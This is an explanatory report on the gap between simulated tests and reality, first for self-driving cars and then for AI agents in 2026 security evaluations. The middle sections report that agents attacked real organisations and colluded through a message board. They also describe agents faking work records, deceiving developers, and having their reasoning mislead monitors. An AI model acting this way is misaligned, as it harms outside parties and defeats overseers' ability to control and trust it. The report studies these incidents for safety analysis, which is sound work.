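$$r_{\text{road}} - r_{\text{sim}} = \sum_s \big(P(s)-Q(s)\big)\,f(s) \;\le\; TV(P,Q)$$

In the worst case, the car always fails in the situations that are more common on the road than in simulation and never fails in the rest. The extra frequency of those situations adds up to exactly the total variation distance, so the gap can't be larger than that.

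If the simulator in the example gets the proportions right apart from the missing encounters, its distance from the road is 0.001, so the real failure rate could be as high as 1,003 per million. The actual rate is closer to 100 per million because the car handles nine in ten of the unfamiliar encounters correctly.

Nobody knows the distance between simulation and reality. A "situation" in this formula has to include everything that affects the car's behaviour, down to the pixels in the camera image. If a simulated child's hair looks like plastic, the car faces a different situation than it would with a real child in the same place, and it may respond differently.

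Measured at that level of detail, the distance may be enormous. Suppose a program looks at an even mix of real and simulated images and sorts 90 per cent of them correctly. The distance is then at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and a bound that allows the car to fail in 80 per cent of encounters is useless. Most of what gives the simulated images away, such as the texture of the asphalt, probably has no effect on the driving. But the formula can't separate harmless differences from dangerous ones. (Software that can recognise a simulator might also behave differently in one, and an AI agent can make the opposite mistake of taking a real system for a test.)

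Developers can try to estimate only the share of real encounters that the simulator leaves out, and they need data from real roads to do so. By the rule of three, if 3,000 real encounters, drawn at random, are all of kinds that the simulator produces, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the missing kinds make up less than about 0.1 per cent of real encounters. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million such encounters. Somebody would also have to notice any unfamiliar encounters. If a car logs the child in the snowsuit as a rubbish bag, the encounter will look ordinary in the record.

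### What researchers have measured

Researchers can't measure the whole gap between simulation and reality, so they compare specific measures, such as how often a detector finds a pedestrian in simulated and real footage, or when the car starts to brake. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence if it is easier than real driving and hides failures. It can also create false alarms by reporting failures that would not happen in reality.

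Developers are more likely to notice when a simulation wrongly shows a failure than when it wrongly shows a success. When a simulated car hits a child, engineers investigate and perhaps repeat the scene on a test track with a dummy. They have much less reason to repeat the scenes in which the car stopped in time.

The studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed give some evidence of both kinds of error. Some failures in simulation did not recur when researchers repeated the test on a physical vehicle. Different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and those results also differed from reality. Some simulators give different results when researchers run the same test twice.

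*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four ways of testing a self-driving car: pure software simulation; "vehicle-in-the-loop" tests, which connect a physical vehicle to a virtual environment; mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to a real scene; and real driving. The software and vehicle-in-the-loop tests simplified important aspects of how a car moves and senses. Mixed reality made perception more realistic without giving up safety or control. The researchers also identified conditions under which a failure in one type of test did not appear in another, and traced these differences to perception, the car's physical response or its driving behaviour. These findings are more useful than a single score for realism because engineers can use them to judge which tests to distrust for which purpose.

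Of the 235 studies in the review, only 12 concern the realism of simulated pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, compared with 56 on camera perception and 50 on the realism of surrounding traffic. A simulator could therefore model cameras and cars very well and still contain children who behave like adults.

The evidence that simulators predict real failures is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Although 132 studies directly compared simulation with reality, only 61 reported more than one of four types of measurement (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes). A study that measures only how lifelike the images are can't establish whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment as a real one. Of the 103 studies that proposed a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality without also measuring it, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether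 their method worked.

### Randomising the simulator

Developers who can't make a simulator match real roads can use domain randomisation, which means varying the simulation so widely that real conditions may fall somewhere within its range. Each training run uses new values for things like tyre grip, sun brightness, camera noise and pedestrian speed, so the software has to learn something that works across all of these versions of the street.

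A car's stopping distance depends on the grip of the road. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres. If it trains only on simulated roads with that grip, it may learn to start braking 15 metres from a child. On a wetter road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 18 metres and hits the child. If the simulator instead varies the braking rate between 4 and 9 metres per second squared, the car must either learn to judge the grip from how quickly it slows when it first brakes, or leave room for the worst case, about 22 metres.

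Randomising can help even though it makes the simulator less like any real street. Let *m* be the share of real encounters that the simulator never produces. For all the others, let *M* be the largest number of times by which any of them is more common on the road than in the simulator. Then

$$r_{\text{road}} \le M\,r_{\text{sim}} + m$$

Suppose the simulated failure rate is at most 3 per million, *M* is 10 and *m* is 0.001. The real rate is then at most 30 + 1,000 = 1,030 per million. Nearly all of that comes from encounters missing from the simulation, so getting the proportions wrong by a factor of ten weakens the guarantee far less than leaving those encounters out. As before, this assumes that the car behaves the same way in a simulated situation as in the real one.

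A simulator randomises only what its engineers thought to vary. If they vary the sunlight but not the clothing, it won't generate a person in a snowsuit. Varying each setting independently can also miss things that occur together in real life, such as a school at half past eight in the morning and a queue of cars with children getting out.

Very wide ranges also cause problems. A designer worried about ice could let the braking rate fall to 1 metre per second squared, at which a car travelling at 30 mph takes about 90 metres to stop. If the car can't tell ice from dry asphalt, it will then have to drive very slowly everywhere or fail some of its training runs. Training can also make the car handle a rare part of the range badly in exchange for smoother driving everywhere else.

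### Finding faults

A simulator can reveal a fault even if events occur in it more or less often than they do in reality. If a simulated child runs out from behind a van and the car hits her, engineers have learned something useful, provided that the same failure would occur in reality. Finding faults is probably the best use of simulation, and it avoids exposing real children to them.

Simulation also lets engineers repeat an encounter with one thing changed, such as how the software classifies the child. They can then run the test for a misjudgement, which is impossible on a real street because no encounter there can be repeated exactly. The EU's rules require that even simulators with random elements be able to repeat a run exactly.

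Finding out how often a car will fail is harder, because serious failures are so rare. To estimate this, Shuo Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to cause a crash. They then corrected the results for how rare such moves are in ordinary traffic.

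The correction is a standard method called importance sampling. Each failure counts in proportion to how common its situation is on the road compared with the test:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}$$

Here *f* is 1 if the car fails in run *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a child dashes into the road in one encounter in 10,000, the car hits one dashing child in 100, and it never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is one in a million, so developers would need about 100 million ordinary encounters to see 100 failures. If they make the child dash in half of all runs, they will see 100 failures in about 20,000 runs. Each failure then counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so the estimate is again one in a million, but it takes 5,000 times fewer runs.

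Training the dangerous drivers was difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and they learn nothing from it. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and kept the critical ones. They tried the method on a real automated car driving among virtual vehicles on a highway track and an urban track, and reported that it made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

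This saves a great deal of testing, but developers still need to know how often each dangerous move happens on the road. If children dash out in one encounter in 1,000, instead of the one in 10,000 assumed in the example, the estimate is ten times too low. Traffic researchers can estimate how often drivers cut in from large collections of recordings. Cruise had much less data on children because its cars had met few of them. The method also can't help with a situation that the model of traffic leaves out, because it only changes how often the situations in the model occur.

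### Why not just drive?

Test driving on real roads exposes cars to snowsuits as often as they actually occur. But Kalra and Paddock showed in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that demonstrating safety this way takes a very long time. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they did no worse. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

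Stronger claims require far more driving. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent either way, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, because the relative margin of error on a count of *k* deaths is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of *k*. If deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of their day would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances, and that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

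Fleets have grown a lot since then. Waymo says its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, which is close to the lowest of RAND's targets. Even without any deaths, 200 million miles would only bound the rate at 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Evidence about less serious crashes builds up much faster. If a type of crash happens once in a million miles, three million miles without one are enough to bound the rate at that level.

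Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's calculation also assumes that the system and its conditions of use stay constant. Road tests rarely meet this assumption; Waymo, for example, changes its software and moves into new cities. A hundred million miles driven in Phoenix are little evidence of how safely a car drives in snow. Strictly speaking, each software update also restarts the count, though most of the old evidence presumably still applies after a small change.

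Road tests and simulation therefore have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to use road tests to learn which kinds of encounter exist and how common they are, then use the simulator to measure how often the car fails in each. Combining the results gives an estimate of the car's overall failure rate that neither method could provide alone. The estimate will still be too low if the car fails in encounters missing from both.

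### What regulators ask of a simulator

The EU has had binding rules on simulated evidence since 2022. A manufacturer that wants to use simulated tests to get a driverless vehicle approved must first show that the simulator is credible. The regulation lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the roads in question.

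The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook" for the authority that approves vehicles. In it, the manufacturer has to list the simulator's assumptions and known limitations, and compare the simulator's output with real measurements, such as detection rates and when the brakes come on. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins to match. The authority reviews all this and may run its own physical tests.

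The regulation lets the manufacturer choose how closely the simulator must match reality, but it has to justify that tolerance as acceptable for the purpose of the test. This is sensible, because a simulator for parking needs different strengths from one for motorways. How well it works depends largely on how hard the authority questions the justification.

The manufacturer must also compare the simulator with reality in enough scenarios to ensure that the two will match in other scenarios. No finite set of comparisons can ensure that. If 300 randomly chosen scenarios all match, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of similar scenarios would fail to match, but it still knows nothing about scenarios it had no chance of choosing.

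The same difficulty can affect physical tests. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. The EU had previously limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The regulation did not change the rules on simulators. Its new track tests use a "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A test with this object can't show that the system would miss a smaller child, although the authority may ask for additional scenarios.

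In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria and that their cars drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An amendment that month added a requirement to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts the forum, had already attached principles for judging simulators to the UN's 2024 rules on driver assistance.

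Like the EU's rules, the UN's draft rules rely more on argument than on numerical thresholds. The manufacturer presents a "safety case", a structured set of claims with evidence for each, including results from simulation, track tests and road tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, notes that it sets no numerical standard of performance and that authorities may demand audits or more testing if the evidence doesn't persuade them.

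How far the UN rules bind a manufacturer depends on the country. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come in two versions. One is binding in places that apply it, which should include the EU and Japan. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose whether to adopt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January that her country was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

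The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026. NHTSA asked for public comment on the UN draft in January, partly to inform any rules of its own, but lawyers at Sidley thought the US would almost certainly not write it into its regulations. For now, a company can put a car on US roads without showing a federal regulator that its simulator is credible.

Some engineers want to approve driver-assistance systems entirely by simulation, because physical tests are slow, expensive and hard to extend to many situations. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares real and simulated results with that aim. This approach seems most promising for standard tests in which a known dummy crosses a known track, because engineers can check the simulator against the physical test it would replace.

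Both the EU and the UN also require manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars after approval. Under the EU's rules, manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay. If they discover a new kind of dangerous scenario and modify the system to handle it, they must also report that within a month. They can then add the scenario to the simulator and test every later version of the software against it, but by then at least one car has usually encountered it on the road.

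## Do AI agents working on computers misjudge where they are and what their actions affect?

AI agents working on computers do misjudge their situation, and in 2026 several attacked real organisations that they treated as part of a test. A mistaken belief explains some of these attacks much better than others. Some agents carried on after recognising that their targets were real, and in the largest incident hundreds of agents joined an attack even though they realised it was out of bounds.

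The agents are language models that can run programs and connect to other computers. Before an agent does anything to a server, it has to estimate whether the server is real or a practice copy, who owns it, whether its instructions allow it to access the server, and whether anyone could undo the result. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to empty a test database but gives it a connection to the live one. The commands and replies look the same in both databases, so the agent deletes the customers' records. This is a misjudgement because the agent would not have deleted them had it known which database it was in. A recent backup would make the deletion nearly harmless.

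### Exercises that reached the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that ran the exercises. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that normally block misuse, to measure what the models could do.

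In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the journalist Kumari lists a case involving Meta's Muse Spark model among similar incidents that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

| Claude model | What it did | What it took the target for | What it did as signs of reality appeared |
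|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | took over an outsider's machine and viewed one person's data | part of the exercise | hardly considered that the machine might belong to an outsider |
| Opus 4.7 | attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied data and deleted records | the intended target | recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on |
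| Mythos 5 | published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security firm's database | part of a simulated internet | explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | part of a replica of the whole internet | concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

It was reasonable for the models to start out believing that everything was simulated. Their instructions said so, and designers of these exercises often add realistic details on purpose. Suppose that such instructions are wrong once in 1,000 exercises, and that each new sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After *k* independent signs, Bayes' rule gives odds of

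$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} = \frac{1}{999} \times 2^k$$

After ten signs, the odds that the environment is real are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. It was reasonable for the models to dismiss a few odd details, but not to keep dismissing them for hours. In practice the signs are not fully independent, because a very good replica would produce many of them at once. The internal research model adopted the theory that it was in such a replica, but that theory should have started with a very low probability, because nobody is likely to copy the entire internet for one exercise.

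Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified the websites' identities and partly because the clocks showed 2026. Both were genuine, but a model trained on older data might well find them strange, so distribution shift may have contributed to the error. When security companies' automatic scanners installed its software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

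Anthropic tested whether the model could have read these signs correctly by showing other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident by itself. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise real systems but didn't apply that ability during the incident. Part of this difference is excusable because the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access.

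### Would they have stopped if they had known?

The internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, so this case seems to meet the test for a misjudgement. But the stop may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually kept attacking.

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it was a legitimate target, because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so it had at least partly misjudged what it was allowed to do. But it almost never questioned its assumption, and an agent that gave enough weight to the harm would have checked before attacking a company it knew to be real.

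In the hardest case, Mythos 5, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, and edited the record to include stronger signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model said that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. But it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, with or without the extra signs. It stopped trying to publish by that route only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet. In 22 per cent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

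Taken literally, the test classes this as a misjudgement, because a model that was certain of the truth gave up its plan. But the model also carried on when it merely thought the target might be real, and the expected-value formula shows why that was wrong. When Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less. Even at 1 per cent, attacking makes sense only if failing an exercise is at least a hundredth as bad as attacking an innocent company. The model said that its next step was only to register an account, and that it would stop if it met a genuine-looking identity check. Still, on its own estimate, it gave far too little weight to the harm to outsiders when it later attacked.

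The order of events also makes an innocent mistake seem less likely. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400, even though it had seen far more evidence by then that the internet was real. The decision to publish seems to have helped produce the model's false belief, whereas an ordinary misjudgement starts with a false belief that leads to a bad decision.

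Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and says it occurred together with recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on the models' own statements.

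It is still unclear how sincere Mythos 5's stated belief was. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when Anthropic told it the answer was a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise, which suggests that it sometimes held back. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Its answers also changed sharply at two points, when the system replaced its long working record with a summary. After the first summary, it almost stopped acknowledging possible harm, and after the second, it acknowledged possible harm about 40 per cent of the time. Its belief may have depended as much on what the summaries happened to keep as on the evidence.

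According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Opus 4.6's incident began when the model accidentally broke its practice target by giving it a network address that was already in use, which made the exercise impossible. Stopping is a sensible fallback after breaking something, but the exercise gave the model no way to do so. It tried eight times to leave, and looked for another way to finish only after those attempts failed.

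Anthropic later questioned this model about the machine it had attacked. The model answered 79 per cent of the time that somebody had built the machine for the exercise, and otherwise that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. These answers are consistent with a genuine mistake, but they don't establish what the model would have done had it known the machine was outside the exercise. Anthropic's main experiments covered only the other three incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is due to investigate all four.

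### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The largest incident of the summer isn't explained by agents being mistaken about what they were attacking. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave each other messages, and eventually attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

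OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

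The agents also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, but OpenAI wasn't using one. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answers to their exercises without breaking into anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have received perfect scores by simply submitting those answers.

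If the agents had known this, they would presumably have submitted the answers and left Hugging Face alone. The test from the start of the report would therefore count the attack as a misjudgement, which seems wrong. A burglar who breaks into a house with nothing to steal would also have stayed at home had he known. He was wrong about what he would gain, but he knew he was committing a burglary. To separate misjudgement from knowing overreach, the test should correct only the agent's beliefs about who will be harmed and what it is allowed to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had those right. Google DeepMind's distinction between mistakes and misalignment leads to the same conclusion, because it depends on whether a system knows that it is causing harm.

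The evidence for what these agents believed is weaker than in Anthropic's cases. About 95 per cent of them were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not question or rerun, so nobody outside OpenAI could correct an agent's belief and see what changed. The records were also so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, which could have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

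An AI agent can also knowingly overstep during routine programming. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that had to delete some files while rewriting a user's code. The user had forgotten to give it a tool for this, so it emptied the files instead. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that they associate with guilt over wrongdoing. The harm was slight because the user wanted the files gone, but the missing tool might have been a deliberate restriction. If the model did recognise that it was overstepping, better information about the files would not have stopped it.

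### The 122 runs in Britain

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs of two security exercises, which involved seven models. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

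Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the agents had better reason to think the sites they reached were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the exercise only by breaking the rules. That belief may have contributed to the behaviour, but it can't explain all of it, because the agent also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

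The agent's recorded reasoning contains mixed evidence about whether it knew the developers it was dealing with were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as writing that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. It could consistently believe both, since a tester could set up accounts on a real website. When someone complained about the code, the agent denied any wrongdoing and swapped in a new malicious version. This deception doesn't show whether it knew the developers were real, because an agent might deceive characters in an exercise as readily as real people.

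In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. A later review provides more evidence. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 continued unauthorised attacks even after AISI repeatedly told it that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that continuing could cause harm. This is strong evidence against a simple misjudgement, because AISI had given the model the missing facts.

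The result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rerun, in which one unambiguous line made Mythos 5 give up its original route. Anthropic inserted that line before the model had committed to its plan. If AISI supplied its information later in the run, the difference could be because the model had already committed to a plan. A model may also disbelieve a statement that its targets are real because it takes the statement to be part of the exercise. AISI also found that the model's reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated to justify what it was doing.

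### Mistaking reality for a test, and a test for reality

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model can mistake reality for a test, as Anthropic's models did, or a test for reality, as US missile-warning staff did in 1979 when a training scenario looked to them like a real attack.

Both errors affect how far developers can trust what they see in tests. Let *h*ₜ be how often an agent does something harmful when it thinks it is in a test, and *h*ᵣ how often it does so when it thinks its surroundings are real. Let *t* be the share of tests that it recognises as tests, and *m* the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. Then

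$$\text{harm rate in tests} = t\,h_t + (1-t)\,h_r$$

$$\text{harm rate in reality} = m\,h_t + (1-m)\,h_r$$

The two rates are equal if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test, or if it is equally likely to think so in both settings. Otherwise, the rate in the test can be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published its software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

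If the models' statements reflect what they believed, and they never cause harm when they think a situation is real, then *h*ᵣ is zero. Suppose they also recognise every test, so that *h*ₜ is 0.3. They would then do harm in 0.3 per cent of comparable real situations if they mistook 1 per cent of them for tests, and in 15 per cent if they mistook half. Their safety would depend mostly on *m*, which a simulated exercise can't measure because everything in it is a test. Developers can show models records from real systems, as Anthropic did with the separate outputs, but Mythos 5 recognised those outputs far better in isolation than during its run.

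Suppose an agent behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested, but acts harmfully in 2 per cent of the situations it considers real. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it acts harmfully in 0.2 per cent of tests (0.1 × 0.02). If it never mistakes real use for a test, it acts harmfully in 2 per cent of real situations, ten times the rate in tests. Testers see how this agent normally behaves only when it mistakes a test for reality, so that mistake helps them.

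Agents don't always behave better when they know they are being tested, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation and expected a scorer to read the record of their work. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with that record. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained faked entries, but the ones the investigators found were small trials.

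More realistic tests would make the results easier to trust, but they could also make it harder for agents to tell a test from reality. Like a driving simulator, a test also provides little evidence about situations its designers left out. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

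A model's false belief can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack because its reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was in danger. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

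Another protection is to make the agent's decisions depend less on whether its surroundings are real. An agent that touches only the systems named in its task won't harm an outsider by mistaking the outsider's server for a simulation. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents named the permitted systems. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with a reminder to leave all other systems alone, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but it stopped in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

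## Would emotions make a system better at judging situations?

Emotions might help a system notice danger sooner, but they might also bias its estimate of how great the danger is. The best-known evidence that people need emotions to decide well comes from patients with brain damage. Several of those patients understood their situation but still chose badly, so their problem may not have been misjudgement.

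The case for emotions begins with appraisal theory. Goldenberg and Gross draw on it when they describe people as evaluating whether an event is new, relevant and controllable. Suppose a driver sees a ball roll out between two parked cars. The ball is new, a child may follow it, and the driver can't control what the child does. She feels a jolt of fear, looks hard at the gap between the cars and moves her foot to the brake. The fear lasts longer than a reflex, so she is still watching the gap two seconds later. The fear fades once she has passed.

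Anger makes people more ready to confront someone and more sensitive to broken rules, while positive emotions widen their attention.

If fear helps a driver avoid misjudgements, it probably does so by directing her attention. A driver who stares at the gap is more likely to see a small shoe under the bumper, which improves her estimate before she weighs her options. The car in the earlier example detected the ball but still used the general figure for children at kerbs, because it had nothing to mark the ball as important.

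### The Iowa Gambling Task

Hole cited the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients to argue that social goals need emotions. Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made terrible decisions in everyday life. Damasio proposed that healthy people learn to connect possible outcomes with bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers. According to *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005), a bad feeling attached to an outcome works as a warning and a good one as an incentive, sometimes without the person's awareness.

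Damasio's group at the University of Iowa studied the problem with a card game. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws one card at a time from any of four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays out, but some also carry a penalty. The player is not told that the game ends after 100 cards. The table shows the first ten cards of each deck, as listed in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

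| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250, $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B lose an average of $25 a card, and C and D gain $25. Someone who drew only from A and B would use up the loan after about 80 cards. But the bad decks look better at first. The first eight cards of deck B win $800, and the penalty comes on the ninth.

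In the most famous version of the experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues also measured the players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Healthy players and patients both reacted after they turned over a card. Healthy players also began to react in the five seconds before they chose from a risky deck, but the patients did not.

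The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask what the players had worked out. The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997) reports that by about card 50 all the healthy players had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. By card 80, seven of the ten knew how to win. The other three never did but still chose well. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them.

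The healthy players seemed to sweat and avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with those decks. Damasio's group concluded that an emotional signal had guided the players before their conscious knowledge did.

### What did the players know?

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they said. The Iowa researchers had asked them to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and a player with a vague idea that deck B was bad might easily not mention it.

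Maia and McClelland repeated the game with 40 students. Half answered the original questions, and half filled in a detailed questionnaire. It asked them to rate each deck and to estimate the win on each card, the number of penalties in ten cards and the size of an average penalty. From the last three answers, the researchers could work out what a student should expect from a deck:

$$\text{result per card} = \text{win} - \frac{\text{penalties in ten cards}}{10} \times \text{average penalty}$$

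The right answers give 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25 for deck B and 50 − 0.1 × 250 = 25 for deck D.

Nearly every student who was choosing well could say which decks were better and give figures that justified the choice. The students reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. In a later exchange, Maia and McClelland (2005) added that by card 50, at least 80 per cent knew on every measure that the $50 decks were the good ones. The Iowa team's healthy players were only starting to have hunches at about that point. Maia and McClelland also noted that the original evidence for good choices before any hunch was not statistically significant.

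This doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided the students, since people can know something and still act for another reason. Maia and McClelland accepted this. They didn't test patients or measure sweating. They argued that healthy people's play can be explained without unconscious feelings.

The sweating may have had another cause. In the original game, the bad decks also had the larger swings between wins and losses. When other researchers gave the good decks the larger swings, players sweated more before choosing from those decks, though they clearly preferred them. So sweating may indicate that a lot is at stake, and not that a choice is bad. Damasio's group replied that sweating could reflect a bad feeling in one game and a good feeling in the other. That's possible, but then players can't tell from sweating alone which deck to avoid, and they need some further signal.

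Bechara and colleagues also replied that Maia and McClelland had attacked a claim the theory doesn't need. In Bechara's account, emotional signals help people act on what they know, whether or not they are conscious of the signals. The patients who identified the bad decks but kept choosing them are the best evidence for this.

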